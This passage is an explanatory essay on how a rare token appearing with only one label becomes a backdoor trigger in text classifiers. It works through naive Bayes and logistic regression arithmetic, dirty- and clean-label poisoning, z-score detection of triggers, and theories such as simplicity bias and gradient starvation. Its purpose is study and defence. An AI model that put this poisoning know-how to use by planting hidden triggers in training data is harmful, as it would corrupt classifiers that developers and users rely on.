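# Why a rare word tied to one label can become a backdoor in a text classifier

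## Text classifiers, spurious correlations and backdoors

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. Spam filters are text classifiers, and so are systems that flag hate speech or sort news by topic. To build most of them, people collect example texts, label each with the correct class, and run a procedure that adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels. The resulting program uses whatever in the texts predicts the labels, including words that have nothing to do with the task. A backdoor is an extreme case of this, in which a word or phrase that almost never occurs in ordinary text appears in the training examples with one label only. The trained classifier then outputs that label whenever the word or phrase appears, and handles all other text normally.

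Suppose a classifier learns to sort film reviews into positive and negative from 10,000 training reviews, 5,000 with each label. The meaningless string "mb" appears in 100 of them, all labelled negative. The string comes from an illustration by He, Xu and colleagues (2023) in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, but the counts are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

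### How training works

Before a classifier processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, but an unusual word may be split into several. For example, one token in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) is "undra", a piece of "Tundra". Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers that represents it in later calculations. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (Dai and Chen, 2019) used 100 numbers per word.

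Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, is the easiest place to see how numbers become a label. *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) represents a short film review as six numbers, including its counts of positive words (three) and negative words (two). The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, 2.5 for the positive words and −5.0 for the negative ones, then adds the products and a constant to get a score z of 0.833. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the score into a number between 0 and 1, in this case 0.70, which is the predicted probability that the review is positive. Since 0.70 is above 0.5, the classifier labels the review "positive".

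Training sets the weights by reducing a measure of error, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If the review above is positive, the loss is −ln 0.70, about 0.36. If it is negative, the loss is −ln 0.30, about 1.20. Tsvetkov (2022) makes the same comparison in her lecture slides, and the loss is again larger when the model is wrong. Gradient descent works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, moves the weight a little that way, and repeats this with further examples. In a classifier with one weight per token, each of the 100 reviews that contain "mb" moves the weight of "mb" towards negative, and no review moves it back.

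Neural networks are trained the same way but have far more weights, and training adjusts their token vectors too. Most people who need a large one start with a pretrained model such as BERT, which Google trained on a great deal of unlabelled text, and continue gradient descent on their own labelled examples. This second stage, called fine-tuning, is short. He et al. passed three times through each training set in batches of 32 texts. For SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences with 67,349 training examples, that is roughly 6,300 small steps.

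### From correlation to shortcut

In the film-review set, "mb" predicts the label perfectly even though it means nothing. A spurious correlation is a statistical link like this one between an input feature and a label in the training data. The link is not part of the task and may not hold when people use the classifier. Task features are the parts of a text's meaning that should decide the label. In a review, these are the praise, the complaints, and any "not" that reverses them.

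Researchers disagree about which correlations count as spurious. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that in language understanding every link between a single word and a label is spurious, even the one between "amazing" and positive reviews, because "amazing" also occurs in negated and sarcastic sentences. They grant that the link helps a classifier built purely for accuracy. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) adopt a purely statistical formal definition that covers any attribute whose presence changes the probability of a label. The disagreement hardly matters for "mb", since nobody would use it to judge a film.

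A correlation in the data becomes a shortcut only if the trained model relies on it. One example from Ravuru and Srivastava is the word "never" in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. "Never" is associated with contradiction at an odds ratio of 2.86, but that alone doesn't show that a model trained on MNLI uses the word. To test this, they had a language model rewrite examples to remove a suspect pattern but keep the meaning, then measured whether the classifier's probability for the label tied to that pattern fell. Nine of ten patterns passed this test on BERT, and six passed on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT that they trained on the same data. None passed on sentiment data. The rewriting often removed several patterns at once, so the effect of any single one is less certain than these totals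 suggest, but evidently one model can rely on a correlation that doesn't affect another.

### Backdoors and their measurement

A backdoor is a shortcut in which a token or pattern, called the trigger, makes the classifier output a particular label, called the target label. In the running example, the trigger is "mb" and the target label is negative. Jin, Wang and Shang (2022), in *WeDef*, require that a model trained on clean data give the same prediction with the trigger as without it, which rules out words that matter to the task. In a sentiment task, "truck" can meet this condition but "happy" cannot.

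The poison rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger. In the film-review set, it is 1% of all reviews but 2% of those labelled negative, so a poison rate means little unless we know which examples it is a share of.

Somebody could have produced the 100 reviews by adding "mb" to favourable reviews and changing their labels to negative, which is dirty-label poisoning, or by adding the token to reviews that were already unfavourable and labelled negative, which is clean-label poisoning. Manoj and Blum (2021) point out in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* that clean-label poisoning is harder to detect, because a person who inspects the texts and labels finds nothing wrong. During training, the model can fit a correctly labelled review from its complaints alone, without using the token, whereas in a mislabelled review the task features point to positive and only "mb"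 accounts for the negative label.

Two numbers describe the result:

- **Clean accuracy** is the share of test texts without the trigger that the model labels correctly.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of triggered test texts, taken from classes other than the target, that receive the target label.

The restriction to other classes is necessary because an unfavourable review containing "mb" should be classified as negative anyway. An unpoisoned model still scores above zero because it makes ordinary mistakes. For two classes and evenly spread errors, Jin and colleagues derive a success rate for such a model of one minus its clean accuracy. A film-review classifier that is 85% accurate therefore has a success rate of about 15% without any poisoning.

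### Two senses of "rare"

A trigger can be rare because it hardly ever occurs in clean text, or because few training examples carry it, and these two kinds of rarity have different effects. The string "mb" occurs only in the 100 poisoned reviews, so every review that contains it is labeled negative. If the trigger were instead a common word found in 4,000 clean reviews, half of them positive, the same 100 poisoned reviews would raise its negative share only from 50% to 51.2% (2,100 of 4,100). The poison rate is 1% in both cases, but in the second the clean reviews leave almost no link between the word and the negative label.

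A trigger can be rare in clean text but common in the training set. He and colleagues, for example, put rare words into 20% of their training examples. The term "rare token" refers only to a word's frequency in clean text, which is separate from the poison rate, the share of training examples that are poisoned. Manoj and Blum prove, for an idealised learner, that the poison rate can be tiny as long as the number of poisoned examples is large enough.

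### What can put the token there

Most of the literature is about backdoors that an attacker plants. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers users who pay an outside company to train their model, or who download one that a stranger trained. He et al. worry more about the large, unchecked datasets on which developers now train models.

A flawed data pipeline could have the same effect. If all the negative reviews came from one website, and the script that copied them left a fragment of page code in the text, that fragment would appear only with the negative label. People who write or select examples also introduce regularities. Gardner and colleagues mention instructions that prime crowdworkers to use particular words, and show that collecting more data with the same biased procedure does not remove the bias.

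Then there is chance. A token that occurs once has, necessarily, one label. Of 1,000 tokens that each occur in five reviews, about 31 will have all five labelled negative by luck alone (one in 2⁵). The z-score that Gardner and colleagues use helps to separate such accidents from real imbalances. It counts how many standard errors a token's label share lies from the share to expect if token and label were unrelated:

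z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the token occurs, p̂ is the observed share of those occurrences with the label, and p₀ is the expected share, which is 0.5 in the film-review set. A token that occurs once scores 1, a token found in five reviews, all negative, scores 2.2, and "mb" scores 10.

A backdoor can arise by accident, although the word suggests intent. Gradient descent works only on the texts and labels, so a faulty script that produces the same training set as an attacker causes the same problem.

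### Origins

Gu and colleagues trace attacks on machine learning back to statistical spam filters. Many of these filters counted how often each word occurred in spam and in legitimate mail, and combined the counts using Bayes' rule. At a conference at MIT in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that a second filter could learn which added words would get a spam message past the first. His attack changed the message but not the first filter's training. The same year, Stern, Mason and Shepherd, at Dalhousie University, added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision, the share of mail marked as spam that really was spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. This was poisoning, but anyone who checked the filter's performance would have noticed it.

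In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues poisoned the training data of an image classifier for street signs so that it mistook a stop sign with a particular sticker for a speed-limit sign. Its accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. The backdoor partly survived retraining on Swedish signs, after which the trigger still lowered accuracy by 25% on average.

Jin and colleagues credit Dai and Chen with bringing the attack to text classification. Dai and Chen targeted an LSTM, a neural network that processes text word by word and keeps a memory of earlier words, using 10,000 IMDB film reviews. They inserted a fixed sentence about having watched a 3D film into 50 to 500 negative reviews and changed the labels to positive. With a 15-word sentence in 100 reviews, the attack success rate was 95.47%, while clean accuracy was 84.37%, against 84.50% for an unpoisoned model. A five-word sentence in 50 reviews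 reached only 57.52%, still far above the roughly 15% that ordinary errors would produce. Each figure is an average over five runs, but all come from one dataset and one type of network. The inserted sentences also used everyday words, and clean reviews lacked only the full sequence, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a single rare token.

Researchers later linked backdoor attacks to spurious correlations. In 2021 Manoj and Blum remarked in one sentence that backdoor attacks can be seen as exploiting "spurious or non-robust features". Xuanli He and colleagues made this idea their main argument in 2023 and used the z-score to filter out poisoned data.

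### The kinds of evidence

The thesis is that the rare word appears mostly with one label in the training data, that training turns this imbalance into a shortcut, and that the backdoor depends on that shortcut. No single method can check all three claims.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation by hand with a word-count classifier | Are one-sided counts enough to produce a backdoor? | Whether neural networks behave the same way |
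| Theory of training | Why would gradient descent favour an easy cue over the task features? | Whether the assumptions fit real models |
| Observation of ordinary datasets | Do one-sided words arise without an attacker? | Which of many overlapping cues a model uses |
| Controlled poisoning experiments | Does adding the token produce the backdoor, and at what poison rate? | What changes inside the model |
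| Measurements inside trained models | When does the link form, and where does the model store it? | Whether the part in question causes the output, until somebody alters it |
| Removal of the correlation | Does the backdoor disappear along with the link? | Whether the removal also took away something else that mattered |

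## A calculation by hand with a word-count classifier

Training a naive Bayes classifier requires only counting. Many early spam filters used this method, which estimates how common each word is under each label and combines the estimates as if words occurred independently. If one-sided counts are enough to create a backdoor in this classifier, then a backdoor doesn't require a neural network or gradient descent.

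The film-review set is the same as before, with "mb" in 100 of the 10,000 reviews, all labelled negative. For comparison, suppose that "excellent" occurs in 1,000 reviews, of which 800 are positive and 200 negative. (People do write that the costumes were excellent and the film was not.)

### Naive Bayes

Each word has a weight, the logarithm of how much more common it is in positive reviews than in negative ones:

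weight = ln [ P(word | positive) / P(word | negative) ]

The classifier adds up the weights of the words in a review, and the sigmoid function turns the total into the probability that the review is positive. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the total starts from zero. Whether a word occurs in a review usually matters more for sentiment than how often it occurs, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, so the calculation here counts each word at most once per review.

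The trigger causes a difficulty straight away. No positive review contains "mb", so its estimated probability under the positive label is zero. Naive Bayes multiplies probabilities, and one zero cancels everything else in the review, however enthusiastic. The usual remedy is add-one smoothing, which adds 1 to every count:

P(word | label) = (reviews with the label that contain the word + 1) / (sum of these counts over all words + number of distinct words)

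If the two labels have equal totals in the denominator, the denominators cancel, and the weights are:

- "excellent": ln(801/201) ≈ 1.38
- "mb": ln(1/101) ≈ −4.62

| Informative words in the review | Total | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| "excellent" | 1.38 | 80% |
| three words as strong as "excellent" | 4.15 | 98% |
| "mb" and one such word | −3.23 | 4% |
| "mb" and three such words | −0.47 | 39% |
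| "mb" and four such words | 0.92 | 71% |

Counting words therefore suffices to produce a limited backdoor. The trigger outweighs three strong words of praise but not four, so the attack success rate would depend on how long and emphatic the test reviews are. A classifier trained without the 100 poisoned reviews would have no weight for "mb", because naive Bayes ignores words absent from its training data.

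The figure of 4.62 depends a good deal on the smoothing. Adding 0.1 to each count instead of 1 would give "mb" a weight of −6.91, and adding 10 would give it −2.40, which two words of praise could overcome. The weight of "excellent" would stay between 1.35 and 1.39, because the added counts are small next to its 800 positive and 200 negative reviews. No real positive review contains "mb", so its positive count comes entirely from the smoothing.

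With add-one smoothing, a token that occurs in k reviews, all with the same label, gets a weight of size ln(k + 1). The weight grows slowly with k, so raising the number of poisoned reviews from 100 to 2,000 would increase it only from 4.62 to 7.60. A meaningless token that occurs in just three reviews, all with the same label, gets the same weight as "excellent".

### Logistic regression

Naive Bayes sets each weight from that word's own counts. Logistic regression adjusts all the weights together, so the weight of "mb" also depends on how well the other words in the same reviews already predict the label. Let yᵢ be 1 if review i is positive and 0 if it is negative, let pᵢ be the probability of "positive" that the model currently gives it, and let xᵢⱼ be 1 if the review contains token j and 0 if it does not. The gradient of the total cross-entropy loss for the weight of token j is

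∂L/∂wⱼ = Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢⱼ

and gradient descent moves the weight a little in the opposite direction. The difference pᵢ − yᵢ is called the residual. It measures how far the model is from the label of that review, and only reviews that contain the token contribute to the sum.

Training starts with all weights at zero, so the model gives every review a probability of 0.5. For "excellent", the 800 positive reviews contribute −0.5 each and the 200 negative ones +0.5 each, so the gradient is −300. For "mb", 100 reviews contribute +0.5 each, so the gradient is 50. The first step therefore moves the weight of "excellent" six times as far as the weight of "mb", which learns more slowly at this stage because it is rare.

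The later steps are easiest to follow if no review contains both tokens and no other word carries any information. The terms for "excellent" cancel once the model gives reviews containing the word a probability of 0.8, because 800 × (0.8 − 1) is −160 and 200 × 0.8 is 160. The word's weight settles at ln 4, about 1.39, which is almost the naive Bayes value. The terms for "mb" never cancel, because every review containing it has label 0. Each term is therefore pᵢ, which is positive however low the weight falls. Each step lowers the weight further, and without some limit on the weights, no finite weight minimizes the loss.

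However, the weight of "mb" falls more and more slowly, because the residuals shrink as it falls and each step gets smaller. With very small steps, the weight of "excellent" has nearly reached its final value, at 1.3, when that of "mb" is only −0.65. After about three times as much training, the two weights are equal in size, and that of "mb" then becomes the larger. To get from there to −4.6, it needs more than 20 times as much training as it has had so far.

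A more general result covers linearly separable data, where some set of weights classifies every training example correctly. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that when logistic regression is trained on such data without regularisation, the direction of its weights converges, very slowly, to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. The overall size of the weights grows without bound, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) emphasises, while the ratios between them stabilise.

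This complicates the contrast with "excellent". A collection of 10,000 reviews may well contain more than 10,000 distinct words, and a classifier with a weight for each word can often fit every training label. If so, the weight for "excellent" has no finite optimum either, and only the ratios between weights matter. The argument about signs still holds, because in the maximum-margin solution each weight is a sum of contributions from the reviews nearest the boundary, and each review's label sets the sign of its contribution. The contributions for "mb" all push towards the negative label, while those for "excellent" partly cancel.

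In practice, developers stop training early or penalise large weights, which is called regularisation. A common penalty adds a multiple of each squared weight to the loss. In the two-token example it has these effects:

| Penalty added for each weight w | "excellent" | "mb" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.39 | no limit |
| 0.5 w² | 1.38 | −3.36 |
| 5 w² | 1.31 | −1.63 |
| 50 w² | 0.90 | −0.40 |

The penalty is the same for both tokens, but only 100 reviews counteract it for "mb", compared with 1,000 for "excellent". A strong enough penalty therefore makes the weight of "mb" smaller than that of "excellent". It also shrinks the weights of useful but uncommon words.

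Regularisation does not always prevent a backdoor either. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that, under stated conditions, a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in a linear model, even with a penalty. One condition is that the example's numerical features can be large. A feature that only records whether a word is present cannot exceed 1, so the result does not carry over directly to "mb".

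### Why wrong labels strengthen the trigger

In naive Bayes, "mb" has a weight of −4.62 under both dirty-label and clean-label poisoning, because it occurs in 100 negative reviews and no positive ones in both cases. In logistic regression, the difference between the two is large because the gradient depends on the residuals.

Suppose that training has progressed far enough for the ordinary words to add 3 to the score of a typical favourable review and subtract 3 from that of a typical unfavourable one. All the poisoned reviews carry the negative label, so the residual is simply the probability of "positive" that the model still gives them:

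| Weight of "mb" | Favourable review, wrong label | Unfavourable review, correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| −3 | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| −6 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |

With correct labels, the residuals are already small when the weight of "mb" is zero, whereas wrong labels keep them large until that weight outweighs the words of praise. If the other weights stay fixed, the amount of training that takes the weight of "mb" to −1 with correct labels takes it to about −6.4 with wrong ones.

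At the start of training, the residuals are 0.5 in both cases because the model has not yet learned anything from the praise or the complaints. The clean-label trigger gets most of its weight early on, and the amount depends on how quickly the model learns the task features.

Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) gave the same explanation in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* for neural networks that classify images. When they restricted the attack of Gu and colleagues to correctly labelled images, it mostly failed. Even at a poison rate of 25% (presumably of the target class, since only its images carried the trigger), the attack success rate exceeded 50% for just one class. The attack worked once they altered the poisoned images to make them harder to classify while keeping the labels plausible to a person. The residual argument predicts this, since the alteration left the labels alone and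 changed only how well the rest of the image accounted for them. The experiment used images, so it cannot by itself establish the size of the effect for words.

The same large residuals can help identify mislabelled examples. Tsipras and colleagues trained a separate classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to compute the loss on each of 50,000 training images, 100 of which they had poisoned. About 20 of the 300 or so images with the highest loss were poisoned, many times more than a random sample of that size would contain.

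### Weight and z-score

When half the reviews are positive, the z-score formula given earlier reduces to

z = (2p̂ − 1) √n

where n is still the number of reviews with the token, and p̂ is now the share with its more frequent label. For a token that occurs with one label only, z is just the square root of n. The table adds two invented tokens to the running example: "and", in 8,000 reviews, and a misspelling, in three.

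| Token | Reviews | Share with its more frequent label | Size of naive Bayes weight | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "and" | 8,000 | 56% | 0.25 | 11.2 |
| "excellent" | 1,000 | 80% | 1.38 | 19.0 |
| "mb" | 100 | 100% | 4.62 | 10.0 |
| "mb", if it were in 2,000 reviews | 2,000 | 100% | 7.60 | 44.7 |
| a misspelling | 3 | 100% | 1.39 | 1.7 |

At a poison rate of 1% of all reviews, "mb" has by far the largest weight among the four tokens in the actual set, but "excellent" and "and" have higher z-scores. A slight imbalance between labels over thousands of reviews can be stronger evidence of an association than a total imbalance over a hundred, yet have much less effect on the prediction for any one review.

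This affects attempts to find triggers by their z-scores. He et al., who filter training data this way, used a poison rate of 20%, which corresponds to the 2,000-review row. In that row, the trigger's z-score is far above every other word's, and trigger words were also extreme outliers in their experiments. At a poison rate of 1%, "mb" would not rank first.

Ranking tokens by p̂ alone would be worse. Earlier studies often used pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of the ratio of a label's share among texts with the word to its share overall. By this measure, "mb" and the misspelling are tied. Gardner and colleagues point out that a strict ranking also puts words that occur once at the top, which is why those studies needed arbitrary frequency cut-offs. The z-score accounts for frequency directly, but it favours very common words. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with three labels,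 the two words with the highest z-scores for the neutral label were "for" and "to".

If the labels are unbalanced, the expected share p₀ changes as well. In *BITE*, Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022) set it to the target label's share of the training set. If 80% of reviews were negative, a token in 100 reviews, all negative, would score 5 instead of 10, since a run of negative labels would be less surprising. They also state that models tend to learn words skewed towards the target label as predictive features. Judging by the table, though, the words with the highest z-scores may not be the ones the model relies on most, because skew affects the weight directly, while the z-score combines skew with frequency.

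### One-sided words by chance

Most words in a text collection are uncommon, so many of them appear under only one label by chance. If a word appears in k reviews and has no connection with the label, the probability that all k labels agree is 2^(1−k), because the first label can be either one and the rest must match it. This probability is 1/2 for a word in two reviews, 1/16 for five and 1/512 for ten.

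If the film reviews contain 10,000 words that occur once, 3,000 that occur twice and 1,000 that occur five times, about 11,560 of these words will be one-sided by chance. About 60 of them occur five times, and naive Bayes gives each of those a weight of 1.79, more than it gives "excellent". A worked example from Jurafsky and Martin shows the same effect with five tiny training reviews. Their classifier labels "predictable with no fun" as negative. It ignores "with", which is not in the training reviews, and each of the other three words occurs in exactly one review. The answer happens to be sensible, but with one review per word, the counts could not have distinguished "predictable" from "mb".

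A one-sided token is therefore evidence of tampering only if it occurs often enough to make luck implausible. For SNLI, Gardner and colleagues set the significance level at 1% and corrected it for testing 28,000 words at once, which gives a z-score threshold of about 5. In the balanced film-review set, a one-sided token would need to occur in about 25 reviews to reach that threshold. (The z-score relies on an approximation that holds only for large counts, and the exact probabilities put the figure at 22.) The token "mb" occurs in 100 reviews, and the chance that all of them would share a label by luck is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹.

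We still can't tell from the z-score how the token got there. The calculation treats reviews as independent, but they often aren't. Thirty people who disliked the same film may all mention its hero by name, which would give the name a z-score above 5 without an attacker or a faulty script.

### What the calculation leaves out

Word-count classifiers ignore context. "Excellent" adds 1.38 to the score even in "not excellent". Jurafsky and Martin describe a simple fix that marks every word between a negation and the next punctuation mark, so "like" after "didn't" is counted as a different word from plain "like". Naive Bayes also adds the full weights of "excellent", "superb", "wonderful" and "masterful", even if they tend to occur in the same reviews and so partly repeat one another's evidence. The finding that four such words outweigh the trigger depends on adding their weights in full.

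A neural network has no single weight for "mb". It represents the token as a vector and processes that vector with the same internal weights that it uses for every other token. The effect of "mb" can therefore vary with the words around it, and a gradient step on a review without "mb" can still change how the network later handles the token, unlike in the word-count classifier, where such a review leaves the token's weight unchanged. Peinemann and colleagues extend their proof to networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, but only for networks that are wide enough and under further assumptions.

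Logistic regression starts with every weight at zero and has to learn from the labels that "excellent" is praise. BERT may need few examples to separate praise from complaint, because its pretrained vectors already reflect how people use the word. If so, the residuals of correctly labelled reviews would shrink early in fine-tuning, which should weaken a clean-label trigger. The residuals of mislabelled reviews would become large just as early, which should strengthen a dirty-label trigger. Fine-tuning also lasts only a few thousand steps, so how far the weights move in that time matters more than the absence of a finite optimum.

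## Theories of why training favours the easiest predictive cue

A word-count classifier cannot use meaning, so it must rely largely on single tokens. A neural network can use negation and context, but gradient descent often produces networks that rely on simpler cues. Most theories about this concern cues that appear in nearly every training example, such as the water behind a waterbird in a photograph, whereas a backdoor trigger appears in very few.

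Frequency matters because a shortcut can either replace the task features or override them. When it replaces them, the network never learns them properly and fails on inputs without the cue. With an override, the network does learn the task features, but the cue has a larger effect on the score wherever it occurs. A backdoor has to be an override, since a backdoored classifier handles ordinary text normally.

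### Simplicity bias

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures how simple a feature is by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy using that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if all positive examples have high values of the feature and all negative examples have low values, and four if the two classes alternate in five blocks along the feature's range.

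They then built datasets of 50 features, each of which determined the label on its own. A single threshold separated the labels on one feature, while on the other 49 the labels alternated between blocks of values. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values across examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones together left it unchanged. Networks still relied on the single simple feature when there were 249 complex ones, although networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones well.

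Fully connected networks still relied on the simple feature alone even when it could predict only 95% of labels. They scored about 95% on test data, though they could have scored 100% by using the complex features.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The training data had one simple feature, one feature whose values fell into three blocks with alternating labels, and many features of pure noise. After a small, fixed number of training steps, the network classifies almost perfectly, and its weights on the simple feature exceed those on the three-block feature by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. The proof covers only that dataset and that early point in training.

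None of the data was text. The most realistic test joined a picture of a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and the networks ignored the photograph. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers used such artificial datasets because they lacked a general definition of a feature. The paper gives a definition for networks with one hidden layer.

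By the counting measure, "mb" is as simple as a feature can be, because it is either present or absent. Sentiment is more complex, since "good" is praise, "not good" is a complaint and "not only good" is praise again. But a classifier that used only "mb" would get just 5,100 of the 10,000 film reviews right, by labelling the 100 reviews that contain it negative and all the others positive. Simplicity may explain why a network learns to use the token, but it cannot explain a network that ignores everything else, because the loss on the other 9,900 reviews would stay high.

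### Gradient starvation

In logistic regression, the updates for all the cues in a review depend on the same residual, so a cue that the model learns quickly shrinks the residual and leaves smaller updates for the other cues. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

Suppose every training review contains two perfectly reliable cues. The strong cue has an input value of 3 in one class and −3 in the other, while the weak cue has values of 1 and −1. The gradient for each weight is the residual times the input value, so the strong cue's weight grows three times as fast. The strong cue's input is also three times as large, so it contributes nine times as much to the score. The table shows this growth when both weights start at zero, with time measured as the number of steps times the step size.

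| Training time | Size of residual | Strong cue's contribution | Weak cue's contribution | Weak cue's contribution if it were the only cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.96 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 4.11 | 0.46 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 6.21 | 0.69 | 4.57 |

By time 1, the strong cue has cut the residual to a fifth of its starting value, so each further step for the weak cue is a fifth as large as its first. At time 100, the weak cue alone would give the correct label a probability of 67%, compared with 99% if the strong cue had been absent from training.

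Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) turned this into a theorem in *Gradient Starvation*. They define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that starvation occurs with cross-entropy loss and a penalty on the weights, for two features of unequal strength that partly share the same examples. The proof assumes the neural tangent kernel regime, in which the network is so wide that training barely changes its internal features, so it behaves approximately like a linear model on fixed features.

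Their experiments went beyond that approximation. In one, the task was to sort digits into 0–4 and 5–9. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. Because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, shape could predict at most 75% of them. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test images. The researchers then added a penalty on the squared size of the network's scores, which they call spectral decoupling, and accuracy rose to 68.4%. (They tuned the penalty with access to the test conditions, so the figure is optimistic.)

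The penalised network had still learned the colour cue. On blank coloured images, where colour was the only information, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network. Unlike the ordinary network, it had also learned enough about shape for shape to outweigh colour. Pezeshki and colleagues make the same point with a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Learning the arrows is harmless in itself, but nothing in training then pushes the network to learn chess.

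"mb" could starve the task features in this way only by reducing the residuals from which they learn. It occurs in 100 reviews and has no effect on the residuals of the other 9,900. Those 9,900 reviews supply 99% of the total residual at the start of training, and they continue to do so until the network has learned to tell praise from complaint. The theory of Pezeshki and colleagues is consistent with this in the limiting case where each feature belongs to a separate example. The response to each feature then depends only on its own strength.

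Starvation can work in the opposite direction, though. Tachet des Combes and colleagues analysed a class in which every example contains one cue and only a fraction λ also contains another. Neither cue ever occurs in the other class. Training stops when the frequent cue alone gives the correct class a probability of 1 − δ. At that point, under their assumptions, the probability that the network gives to an example with only the rare cue is at most

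1 / (1 + e^(−λ ln((1 − δ)/δ)))

This is very close to clean-label poisoning. In the film-review set, "mb" occurs in 2% of the negative reviews, so λ is 0.02. If training continues until complaints alone give the negative label a probability of 99.99%, a text containing only "mb" gets at most 55%. The token perfectly predicts the label where it occurs, but the network has barely learned it, and a word or two of praise would outweigh it.

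The bound depends on strong assumptions. Examples of the same class must resemble each other more than they resemble any example of the other class, the initial weights must already separate the two classes, and the frequent cue must be identical in every example. Complaints in real reviews vary, so "dreadful" might occur in fewer negative reviews than the trigger "mb", making the trigger the more frequent cue. Even so, the result is a useful correction to the idea that a network will learn any token that always appears with the same label.

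Dirty-label poisoning avoids the problem of task features leaving little error for the trigger to reduce. When a positive review is labelled negative, its praise predicts the wrong label, so the residual stays large and training keeps strengthening the trigger until it outweighs the praise.

### Margins

On separable data, unpenalised logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that still gives every training example a score of at least 1 in the correct direction. According to *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026), *Don't Blame Dataset Shift!* (Puli, Zhang, Wald and Ranganath, 2023) treats this preference for large margins as a main cause of shortcut learning in linear networks trained with cross-entropy.

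Suppose the task features give every review a value of +1 or −1, always matching the label, and a spurious cue gives +3 or −3, also matching. A weight of 1 on the task features alone would classify every review correctly. But a weight of 0.1 on the task features and 0.3 on the cue gives the same scores and reduces the sum of the squared weights from 1 to 0.1. Nine tenths of each score now comes from the cue, so the classifier mislabels any review in which the cue is reversed. It relies on the cue, even though the task features fit the data perfectly, because the cue's larger values allow smaller weights.

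With only two features, one training review with a reversed cue stops the classifier from relying on the cue. But if that review also contains nine words found in no other review, the classifier can fit it through those words and keep relying on the cue for the rest. In the maximum-margin solution, the cue then supplies 0.64 of an ordinary review's score and the task features supply 0.36, so the classifier still mislabels new reviews with a reversed cue. With ten such exceptions, each containing nine unique words, the cue's share falls to 0.18 and the classifier labels these new reviews correctly.

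A rare token is different again, because most reviews lack it and the task features have to fit those alone. That fixes the task weight at 1. The weight of "mb" then depends on the reviews that contain it:

| Reviews containing "mb" | Weight of task features | Weight of "mb" | Score of a favourable review with "mb" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly unfavourable, correct label | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mildly unfavourable (task value −0.5), correct label | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
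| Clearly favourable, labelled negative | 1 | −2 | −1 |

In the top row, the task features already give every review its required score, so the token gets no weight. In the middle row, the task features could do the same with a weight of 2, but using "mb" to supply part of the score keeps the weights smaller overall. The token can then override the task features, but only weakly. As long as the task features point to the correct label, the token's weight stays below 1 in size, which is too little to flip a clearly favourable review but could flip a lukewarm one. This fits the image experiments of Turner, Tsipras and Mądry in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, where correctly labelled poison worked much better on images that were harder to classify.

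Only the mislabelled reviews produce a proper backdoor. In practice, their number matters a great deal, because fine-tuning ends long before the weights reach the maximum-margin solution, and a token that appears in one review gets few updates. The number would not affect the maximum-margin solution itself, because one such review imposes the same requirement as a hundred.

Lim and colleagues dispute that margins are the whole story. They studied linear networks on data that fall into groups, with most examples in groups that share a spurious feature. Spectral decoupling discourages large scores and so removes the pressure towards a large margin. They proved that as the penalty becomes very strong, the boundary approaches the one that squared-error training would produce, and that boundary still leans towards the features of the largest groups. In the simplest case, where each group has its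 own feature at right angles to the rest, the size of a feature's weight is

π m / (v + π m²)

where π is the group's share of the data, m is the size of its feature, and v is the average variance within groups. Take a group with 98% of the data and another with 2%, both with m = 1. If v is 0.1, their weights are 0.91 and 0.17. If v is 0.001, they are 0.999 and 0.95.

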